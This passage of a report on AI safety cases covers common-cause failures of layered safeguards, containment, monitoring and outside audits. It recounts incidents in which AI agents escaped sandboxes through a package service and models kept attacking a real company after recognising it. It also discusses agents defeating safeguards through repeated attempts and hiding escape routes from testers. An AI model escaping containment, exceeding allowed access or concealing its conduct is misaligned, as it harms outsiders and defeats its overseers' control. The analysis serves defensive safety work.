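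OpenAI detected the problem about as well as anyone could ask, but this made little difference because it could not act on what it knew. Claim 4 for the coding agent has the same weakness. Engineers rely on some service to end a run within 15 minutes, and if a new log collector overloads that service, the company can no longer stop the run, even though its records have improved. The company should therefore put a new safeguard through the same process as the package source. A log collector in the sandbox adds a connection, which reopens claim 3.1, and it may affect the timing of the drills behind claim 4.2.

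OpenAI planned to roll out infrastructure changes in stages, test detection by deliberately introducing bad changes, and make the data plane less dependent on the control plane. It also planned an emergency way for engineers to reach the control plane in any circumstances. This fixes the lockout but needs care, because it creates powerful access meant to work when other things have failed. The search for credentials that supports claim 1.2 would have to include this emergency access.

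### Settings that other companies hold

A drift tool can compare only the settings it can read. A vendor may control the ticket system's settings, the developer who hosts the model may control its version, and a contractor may run the test environment. In each case the company's belief about the configuration rests on a contract or a conversation, as Anthropic's did when it thought its partner's machines were offline. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) cites earlier work that contrasts "the world as imagined" when people write a safety case with "the world as observed" in operation. The company may have no way to observe an environment that a contractor runs.

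The company can ask the contractor to export the settings and report every change, and can add those settings to the baseline. It can also test the claim directly by attempting the kind of connection that could have exposed Anthropic's error. The direct test is better evidence, because an export shows only what the contractor's tool reports, and the contractor may have misunderstood which settings mattered. The company can treat a missing or late report as a reason to stop, as it does a failed drift check.

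A vendor that serves several developers can also cause the same fault at all of them, a common-cause failure that crosses company boundaries. Suppose ten developers each build their own test environment, and each has a 5% chance of leaving it connected to the internet by mistake. There is a 40% chance that at least one of them makes this mistake, but practically no chance that all ten do. If all ten buy from one vendor that builds every environment from the same template, the chance that any of them has the fault falls to 5%, but if one has it, they all do.

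On average, faults affect the same number of developers whether ten of them share a vendor's environment or each builds its own, and a specialist vendor may well make fewer mistakes than ten separate teams. But a shared fault is harder to find. Developers who compare results will see that their environments agree, and may take this as confirmation. A regulator who reads all ten safety cases could also easily count the same environment as ten pieces of evidence. A developer that discovers the fault can quickly correct its own copy, but the other nine will keep relying on theirs until somebody tells them, so their contracts should require the vendor to do so.

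## Can strong infrastructure make up for an untrustworthy model?

A safety case may list a sandbox, a firewall and a monitoring system as three protections around a model that nobody fully trusts. How far they make up for the model's faults depends on how often all three fail together. A single fault can defeat several of a company's safeguards at once, just as a fault in one vendor's template can expose every developer who rents a test environment built from it.

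### One in a million or one in a thousand

Suppose each of three safeguards fails once in every 100 times the company needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same occasion is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that defeats all three. The common cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009, and the chance that all three do so at once is 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. The total is

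0.001 + 0.0000007 ≈ 0.001,

or one in 1,000. That is a thousand times worse than the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, makes the same point with two barriers.

Adding a fourth safeguard that shares the common cause would leave the result at one in 1,000. Making each of the three safeguards ten times more reliable would improve it only to one in 10,000 if 10% of failures were still shared. To get back to about two in a million without better safeguards, the company would have to show that no more than one failure in 10,000 is shared. It will never see enough failures to measure that, so it has to argue from the design by showing what the safeguards do and don't have in common.

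Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten have a joint failure probability of one in ten billion if they fail independently, and one in ten if they always fail together. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 100 times. Adding a second, equally reliable one that shares half its failures reduces the joint failure rate to about one in 200, whereas adding one that fails ten times as often, but independently, reduces it to one in 1,000.

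Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models behave as intended and tentatively found that many of them share failure modes. They left out monitoring, but they think approaches that differ this much from the seven are promising additions. Their analysis is theoretical, but it suggests that adding a firewall to a well-trained model helps more than another round of similar training would, provided that the firewall doesn't share a weakness with the other infrastructure.

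### What safeguards share

The coding agent's company could lose several safeguards at once in at least four ways:

| Common cause | How it could arise | What fails together |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | One administrator's login can edit the network rules, the agent's permissions and the log store's settings | Network limits, permissions and logs |
| Shared host | The sandbox, the agent program and the software that forwards log records run on one machine, and the agent breaks out of the sandbox | Isolation, limits on the agent's actions, and logs |
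| One wrong setting | The sandbox's firewall and the mirror's firewall both take their allowed addresses from one file, which contains a mistake | Both network barriers |
| One team's belief | The platform team is sure that the sandbox is offline, so nobody tests the connection or watches the traffic | The network barrier and the means of noticing that it has failed |

Engineers can find the first three by tracing logins, machines and files. A belief can do the most damage, and tracing these won't reveal it. Anthropic believed its partner's test environment was offline, so it left out its usual classifiers and monitoring, which it says would have blocked what the models did. The instructions included the same belief, so the models started out thinking that nothing they found was real. One mistake about the network therefore left the tests without network isolation, led Anthropic to omit its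 usual safeguards, and misled the models.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends building protection channels on different technologies, signal paths and power sources. Data storage engineers similarly keep copies on separate racks and power supplies. For the coding agent, this could mean a second firewall with its own administrator and address list, and a log store in a separate cloud account.

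Using different suppliers or authors helps less than one might expect. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and John Knight found that programs people write independently to the same specification do not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. It also describes a newer experiment on programs from twelve AI models, in which combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

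Companies that have one AI model write code, another review it and a third test it should therefore not multiply the three failure rates. The experiments measured how models write programs, not how they review them, so the figure of one half may not carry over, but there is little reason to expect models to be more independent when they review. Reviewers may also read the same faulty evidence. For example, if the repository service doesn't record refusals, every AI reviewer that relies on its log will miss them. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that a diverse group of checkers gives no protection against shared faulty evidence.

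### An agent that keeps looking

The one-in-100 failure rates describe faults that happen by chance. Three independent safeguards would all fail by chance on the same occasion about once in a million occasions. An agent that is trying to escape can make repeated attempts, and if the safeguards it has defeated stay defeated, it can defeat them one at a time. With a one-in-100 chance per attempt, it needs on average about 100 attempts for each safeguard, or 300 in all.

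Stopping the agent early restores most of the protection. Suppose that the company ends a run automatically at the third refusal. The agent must then get past all three safeguards with no more than two refusals on the way, which has a probability of

0.01³ × (1 + 3 × 0.99 + 6 × 0.99²) ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. If the agent tried this in each of 10,000 runs, which is five days' work at 2,000 runs a day, the chance of at least one success would be about 9%. The calculation assumes that the company's systems notice every refusal and that one run can't pass on what it learned to the next. OpenAI's network rules refused an agent's direct connection on 9 July, but the agent went on working and found another way out.

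Even this calculation is too simple, because it assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. A flaw in a package service either exists or doesn't, and a weak model may fail to find it in a million attempts while a stronger one finds it in an afternoon. No single failure rate for the service holds for both models. A company that measured how often its sandbox failed during two years of ordinary use has learned almost nothing about how it would hold up against the stronger model.

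A containment claim therefore has to state the capability it holds against. Claim 3.1 in the coding agent's safety case is that the sandbox can connect only to four services. A more honest version would add "when the agent inside is no better at finding software flaws than the models that attacked a copy of the sandbox in March, runs in at most 40 copies, and works for at most eight hours". The number of copies can matter as much as skill. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, notes that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. A test against 40 agents is weak evidence that a sandbox would contain 10,000.

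The qualification applies even to claims that seem to have nothing to do with skill. A permission list shows whether an agent has the right to merge, but the safety case also assumes that the repository service enforces the list, and therefore that no agent in use can make the service ignore it. That assumption should expire when the company adopts a stronger model, even if nobody has changed a setting.

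According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines propose attacking the sandboxes with saved copies of the model in training. This keeps the attacker's skill close to that of the model inside, but the model continues to improve after each copy is saved. The safety case therefore needs either a margin for that improvement or a schedule for new attacks, such as one whenever scores on hacking tests rise by a stated amount. A model trying to escape might also not report the best route it finds. Testers could check for this by planting known faults and seeing whether the model reports them.

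### Six runs under one wrong setting

The rule that n tests without a failure limit the failure rate to about 3/n holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose Anthropic had looked at 1,000 runs in its partner's environment, found no break-ins, and concluded that containment fails in fewer than 0.3% of runs. If all those runs used machines with the same open connection, they would count as one observation of whether the environment was offline, or as none if no model tried the connection.

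Statisticians who run surveys have a formula for partial dependence. If the results in a group have correlation ρ with one another, n of them are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 runs are worth about ten, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 26%. With ρ = 1 they are worth one.

The harmful runs also overlap. Four of the six involved the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, on the same exercise, in which the fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website's domain, so they are close to one event repeated four times. The other two were separate exercises with different models. In the "six runs in 141,006", then, one mistake about the network came to light in three ways. Testing the connection once in each of 20 environments from different builders would be better evidence of whether such environments are offline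 than another 100,000 runs in this one.

### OpenAI's four layers

In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI sorts its safeguards into four layers, so that if one fails, the others prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. 日本時事新聞 lists them:

- Alignment: training the model to behave as its developers intend.
- Security and sandboxing: limiting the files, tools and networks that the model can use.
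- Blocking safeguards: checking users' requests and the model's actions, and stopping dangerous ones.
- Monitoring and response: spotting unusual behaviour, investigating it and stepping in.

OpenAI relies on different layers at each stage:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains, tests and uses it in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
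| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says models need strict containment during research because their safety training is unfinished, researchers sometimes use them in larger groups than the public does, and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one. Once employees start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk.

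OpenAI concludes from the July break-in that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone" when a model is highly capable. In September, monitoring detected the containment failure, but the run continued for more than two hours, so detection is a weak second layer without a working way to stop the run.

The four layers partly depend on each other. Monitoring depends on what OpenAI calls monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. If training taught a model both to cheat and to keep quiet about it, alignment and monitoring would fail together. Alignment also affects how well containment works. Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox in one run out of 1,000, and the sandbox fails against one attempt in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a one in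 a million chance of escape per run, but a model that tries once will probably try again, so the sandbox's chance of failing in those runs is higher than one in 1,000.

This makes the shift between stages riskier than it looks. In research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and network barriers, which aren't learned. In deployment it relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitors, which all depend on learned models and may miss the same problems. This seems hard to avoid, because a model without access to anything is of little use to OpenAI's employees. But the rates in the calculation are also hardest to estimate in deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, so its evidence comes from proxies. It adds that a test which looked realistic to one generation of models may be obvious to the next.

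The coding agent's permissions should therefore stay tight after deployment, even when the model has behaved well and it is tempting to loosen them. They are among the few remaining safeguards that don't depend on how the agent or its monitor was trained.

### Environment or model?

Commentators disagree about what mainly went wrong in 2026, and many in security and law blame the environment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls OpenAI's breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's. A legal commentary published by Mondaq argues that the risk lies in the environment rather than the model. Gradient Flow's *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* argues more generally that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger one that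 is tightly contained. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Sophos sells security products, and Anthropic would rather customers doubted its test setup than its models, but these interests don't make the argument wrong.

Others think the model's behaviour is the main problem. *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which evaluates AI models, as saying that OpenAI's models understood that the company did not want them to break out and "did it anyway". Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, about a separate case in which OpenAI took an internal model offline to build new safeguards. He praises OpenAI for acting, but writes that patching each problem as it appears means "sitting on a time bomb". He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence,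 but not as a medium- or long-term solution if a company knows that its models will get round restrictions to finish a task.

Anthropic's incidents are a partial test, because three models had the same open connection but reacted differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. An unreleased research model worked out that its target was real and stopped.

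The environment can still be the main cause for the purpose of prevention. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm in all six runs, whichever model was inside. A model that always stopped on recognising a real target would have cut short the four Opus runs, but it would not have prevented the Mythos incident, because Mythos believed the target was simulated. The research model did stop, but only after it had broken into a company's application. For these incidents, the environment better explains why harm occurred, and the models' behaviour helps explain how far it went.

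The Opus runs still reflect badly on the model. Access had been left open by mistake, but that does not excuse the model for continuing after it recognised that the system belonged to someone else.

The comparison between the models is also weaker than it looks, because each worked on a different exercise and the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the exercise. The research model may have seen clearer signs that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions. The Mondaq commentary suggests that the newest model's reaction shows that restraint can be trained, but one run by one model is weak evidence for that.

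The environment explanation fits OpenAI's incidents less well. In July the company closed the routes it knew about, but an agent got through another within a day of tests resuming. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after July proved insufficient. When agents keep looking for gaps, each repair works only until they find the next one, so making them less inclined to look is very valuable. Mowshowitz's argument applies much more strongly to OpenAI's incidents than to Anthropic's.

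ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety. If these allegations are true, culture would be a common cause of failures in several layers, because the same pressure can leave a service badly configured, a model's bad habits uncorrected and an alert unanswered. Consistent with this, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet in May and did not stop the work. But it is hard to tell from one case whether the cause was a careless culture or an ordinary failure to pass on a message.

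### What full disconnection would cost

If nobody trusts either the model or the settings, a developer can physically disconnect the machines. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues for this kind of stricter isolation in Gold's *What went wrong* (2026). She says it might require flying engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, expects similar inconvenience but doubts that the extra security justifies it.

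Whether disconnection is worthwhile depends on how much harm it would prevent. Suppose disconnection costs a developer $500 million a year in staff, travel and slower research, and cuts the yearly chance of a severe breach from 5% to 1%. It pays for itself if an average severe breach costs more than $500 million / 0.04 = $12.5 billion. These numbers are invented, but a company and the public might decide differently because much of the loss would fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. A company that counts only its own losses will find disconnection too expensive more often than it should.

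Anthropic's incidents support Adler. If the systems had been physically disconnected, the differences between the three models would not have mattered to outsiders, but running a connection test that takes minutes and then closing the open path would have had the same effect. The case for disconnection is stronger at OpenAI, where agents found new ways out through services that the company had left connected on purpose. Disconnection would not have stopped agents on the same cluster from leaving each other notes or reading credentials stored there.

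Disconnection also makes monitoring harder, which is one reason OpenAI kept some connections. A link that physically carries data in only one direction would let log records out without letting anything in. The agent could still put information into those records, but it could not receive replies from an outside service. Staff would have to send any stop instruction by another route, or the cluster would have to stop runs automatically.

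None of this applies to internal deployment, where the model needs live connections to do its work. A developer that has kept a model disconnected until then will have learned little about what it does with a real connection, because the model has never had one to misuse. Anthropic wants developers to discuss more openly how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to testing against the danger it creates.

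## Who can check these claims from outside the company?

Most of what the public knows about the networks, accounts and logs at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the two companies. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist James Mickens calls their descriptions of the summer's break-ins plausible, but says outsiders can't tell whether the companies left anything out. Outsiders can't check a safety case for omissions either when only its author can see the evidence.

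An outside assessor would need different material for each component. Developers usually publish much less detail, either in a safety framework or in a system card, which is released with a new model and reports its test results and safeguards. The first three entries in the last column follow the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties.

| Component | What an assessor needs | What a developer usually publishes |
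|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Exported policies for every account the agent can act through; a login with the agent's rights, to try forbidden actions | A statement that only authorised staff have access and that someone reviews it regularly |
| Network paths | The network rules; a map of services and their outgoing connections; permission to try connections from the sandbox | A statement that models run in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default" |
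| Logs | Records from times the assessor picks; saved hashes to check them against; permission to create test events | A statement that the company logs and monitors activity |
| Configuration | The baseline, every change since then, and drift reports | Usually nothing beyond the model's version |

The published statements may all be true, but a reader who learns that egress (outgoing traffic) is restricted "by default" still doesn't know which services are exceptions. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through one such exception, the package service.

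System cards mostly report on the model, often the version about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model as on the model itself, for example whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

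The right to test is probably the most useful item in the table, because the company produces the policy files, maps and change records itself and may have made the same mistake in all of them.

### Examine, interview, test

Security auditors have an established way to collect this kind of evidence. SP 800-53A, which NIST (2022), the US standards institute, updated in January of that year, gives assessors a procedure for each control in a large catalogue. A company can follow the procedures itself or bring in an independent assessor, according to NIST (2021). *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* defines the three methods:

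- **Examine** means reading, inspecting or observing something, such as a policy, a piece of software or a routine activity.
- **Interview** means talking to the people involved, singly or in groups.
- **Test** means operating a mechanism or activity under stated conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen.

To check that the coding agent has least privilege, an assessor would examine its permission list, interview the engineer who decided what access it needs, and test the limits by trying to merge a change from its account. Interviews can reveal things no document contains. For example, an engineer may mention that the team renamed a branch last month, and the assessor then knows to check whether the merge rule still applies to that branch.

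The Art of Service's *Depth and Coverage Considerations in Tailoring* lists three levels of rigour for the depth and coverage of each method: basic, focused and comprehensive. In a basic test, the tester knows nothing about the system's internals, while in a comprehensive test the tester has the full design. A basic test is poor evidence for a containment claim, because a capable agent may spend days learning its surroundings. OpenAI's October red-team campaign was near the comprehensive end.

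An assessor who checks only a sample may miss a problem. Suppose a company has 400 accounts, one of which has a right it shouldn't have, and the assessor checks 40 at random. The chance of finding the bad account is 40/400, or 10%. Software can easily check the permissions on all 400 accounts, but full coverage is much harder with interviews. If the company picks the 40 accounts, or the people an assessor may speak to, the calculation no longer holds and the chance of finding the problem could be zero.

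### What a control audit leaves out

A control audit shows that each control exists and works. A safety case must also show that the controls together prevent the harm. If C₁ to Cₙ stand for the statements that each control works, and H for the harm, an audit can establish

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ,

but to conclude ¬H the company also needs

(C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) → ¬H.

Nobody can establish the second statement by checking the controls one at a time. In the coding-agent example, the permission list, the merge rule, the network rules and the log could all pass an audit, and the agent could still do harm through a comment on the operations team's tickets. Knight Capital's compliance staff relied on this kind of check in the year before its accident.

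A good audit comes closer to a safety case. NIST wants assessors to verify that controls exist and achieve the desired outcomes, and a thoughtful assessor will ask what an outcome is for. But the assessor ties outcomes to individual controls, so the audit produces a list of findings without an argument that the list covers enough.

OpenAI's framework cites two kinds of outside assurance, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm checks whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 certifies the company's system for managing information security. Both are useful evidence for lower-level claims, such as that someone reviews access every quarter. Neither requires an auditor to check whether an agent could use a package service to reach the internet.

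Whoever assesses the safety case therefore needs more than an auditor does, including a system diagram, the system's boundary, the list of assumptions, and time to look for defeaters. Google DeepMind's case came without a system diagram, so its outside reviewers in April 2026 could not tell exactly what it covered.

### What companies have promised and what the law requires

Four recent instruments bear on outside checking:

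| Instrument | Is it binding? | Who checks from outside? | Is infrastructure in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | An external auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | Yes, in general terms |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | The state receives incident reports; no compulsory audit | Partly, where it bears on stolen model weights or catastrophic harm |
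| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Depends on what the auditor checks the company against |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties | The EU's AI Office | Yes, mainly to protect model weights |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September. They promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord covers infrastructure, since the first layer includes preventing models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

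The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent auditors must be, what methods they use, or whether anyone publishes the results, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. No agency supervises compliance, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise. The signatories ask the external auditor only to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This is a control audit, so a company can fully keep its promise without anyone arguing that its controls are sufficient.

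SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including risk from models that evade oversight. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An agent that copies a few private code repositories falls far below that threshold, although the route it used might allow something much worse.

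*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies know the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, but keeps the power to verify their claims. Open questions in California include which companies the rules should cover, how to sort incoming incident reports, and how detailed the frameworks should be.

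How much detail companies must disclose matters most for infrastructure. OpenAI's framework gives containment one sentence, under "insider threats" next to staff screening, and a regulator couldn't verify it without asking for much more information. The objection to requiring more detail is that a public description would help intruders and would soon be wrong, because network designs change every few weeks. California could avoid both problems by asking companies to publish the claims and show officials the evidence. Under SB 53, developers may already redact published documents for security reasons, but they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

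Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory. If auditors check a developer only against its own framework, they will be able to test infrastructure only where the framework makes a definite promise. "Restricted egress by default" would be hard to fail, whereas an auditor could test a promise that no service in the training cluster can relay an agent's traffic. Companies will therefore have a reason to write vaguely unless the state sets a minimum standard.

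The EU Code's security provisions are more specific. They cover unreleased weights, the interfaces through which staff reach them, insider threats and independent security checks. They also treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, which is probably why OpenAI's framework puts sandboxing where it does. To comply, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is closer to a safety case than anything in the accord. But the AI Office sees the full documents while the public gets a summary, and logging duties such as those in Article 12 of the AI Act belong to a separate set of rules for high-risk systems.

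### Secret designs and published ones

Mickens points out that OpenAI has good reason not to publish a detailed description of its sandboxes, even though more people looking at the design would find more of its faults.

How much secrecy helps depends on the attacker. A criminal who wants to steal model weights would gain a lot from a map of the network. An agent already inside can map the network itself, as OpenAI's agents did, so a safety case shouldn't count secrecy as protection against the model. Publication might still help the agent a little, because a future model could learn about its sandbox from public text during training.

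Companies also keep information secret for their own benefit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power or training. A reader who sees a redacted paragraph can't tell which reason applies. A partial remedy is to let outside reviewers read the omitted text. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used a version of an Anthropic risk report containing five passages that the public version omits, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier review of a sabotage risk report, METR (2026) also judged whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions were good.

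Secrecy is hardest to defend when it covers the standard itself, because the public can't know what it means for a model to pass a test they aren't allowed to read. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release.

A developer could publish a lot about its infrastructure without giving attackers much help. For example, it could report that four services in a cluster have outside connections, and that an outside team that attacked them in October found eight of the ten faults the developer had planted. Readers would learn far more from this than from current system cards.

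### Evaluators inside the company

The main candidates are embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with something like an employee's access and report publicly. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

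None of the three exclusions would stop METR from checking network rules or permissions, though the first would limit checks of customer usage logs. The exclusions matter less than which employee's access METR gets. An employee who assesses risk often can't export a cloud account's permission policies or open a connection from a training machine. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's own proposal in October asked for access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions.

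OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, and their subjects are mostly the model:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models subvert their developers' intentions.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training.
- METR is assessing misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and intends to test its monitors.

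ITPro reports that the assessors can access source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation where needed, so they may find problems with permissions or networks. But none of their announced roles includes checking containment, which failed in both July and September.

Outside assessors' access to people is also restricted. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. It is right about the lack of standards, but the restriction seems badly chosen, because a list of people to interview in June could easily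 have left out the OpenAI team that had seen agents reaching the internet in May.

Apollo accepted another condition that is easier to defend. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can say so. Employees can be wrong, and an auditor would also treat an interview as a lead to check by examination or testing.

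A small outside team can't check everything at an AI lab. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total and delegated much of their reading to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' analysis as often wrong or missing key details. A small team could get furthest on infrastructure, because ordinary software can analyse a permission policy exhaustively, while no comparable tool exists for a million pages of transcripts.

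The companies also choose their own evaluators, which makes independence a problem. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The pool of qualified people is also small. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, and another at Transluce.

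*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish. That is sensible for an open network route if there is a deadline. Without one, a slow repair could delay an embarrassing report indefinitely.

Evaluators who hold such material become targets for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models this year and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An organisation with the network maps of several AI companies would attract much more effort from attackers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. This reduces the danger, but assessors there read the evidence on machines that OpenAI controls.

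### Reproducible builds and published hashes

Outsiders can check some claims without trusting an evaluator. If two people compile the same source code, the resulting programs usually differ slightly, because compilers insert details such as the time and folder names. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. An assessor who has read the package mirror's code, for example, can then compare hashes to confirm that the program the company distributes to its servers came only from that code. Apple does something similar for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI requests. It publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and its devices send data only to servers that prove they are running a published version.

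This depends on attestation, so it usually misses settings that a program loads later. It also doesn't find flaws. Every copy of Brotli built from the released source before October's fix would have matched perfectly and still contained the flaw. Someone also needs access to the source code, which AI companies rarely publish for their internal systems.

On the day a company signs the safety case, it can hash the baseline configuration and publish only the hash, which keeps the details of its network private. If an investigator gets the file six months later, they can use the hash to check whether anyone has altered it since. But an attacker who can guess the whole file except for which of 65,536 network ports is open could use a laptop to hash every possibility in about a second and find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and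 giving the number only to assessors.

As with hashed logs, a matching hash doesn't show that the original file was accurate or complete. If the company had left the name service out of its map of outgoing connections, the published hash would still have matched the map, and an assessor would have found the route only by trying it.
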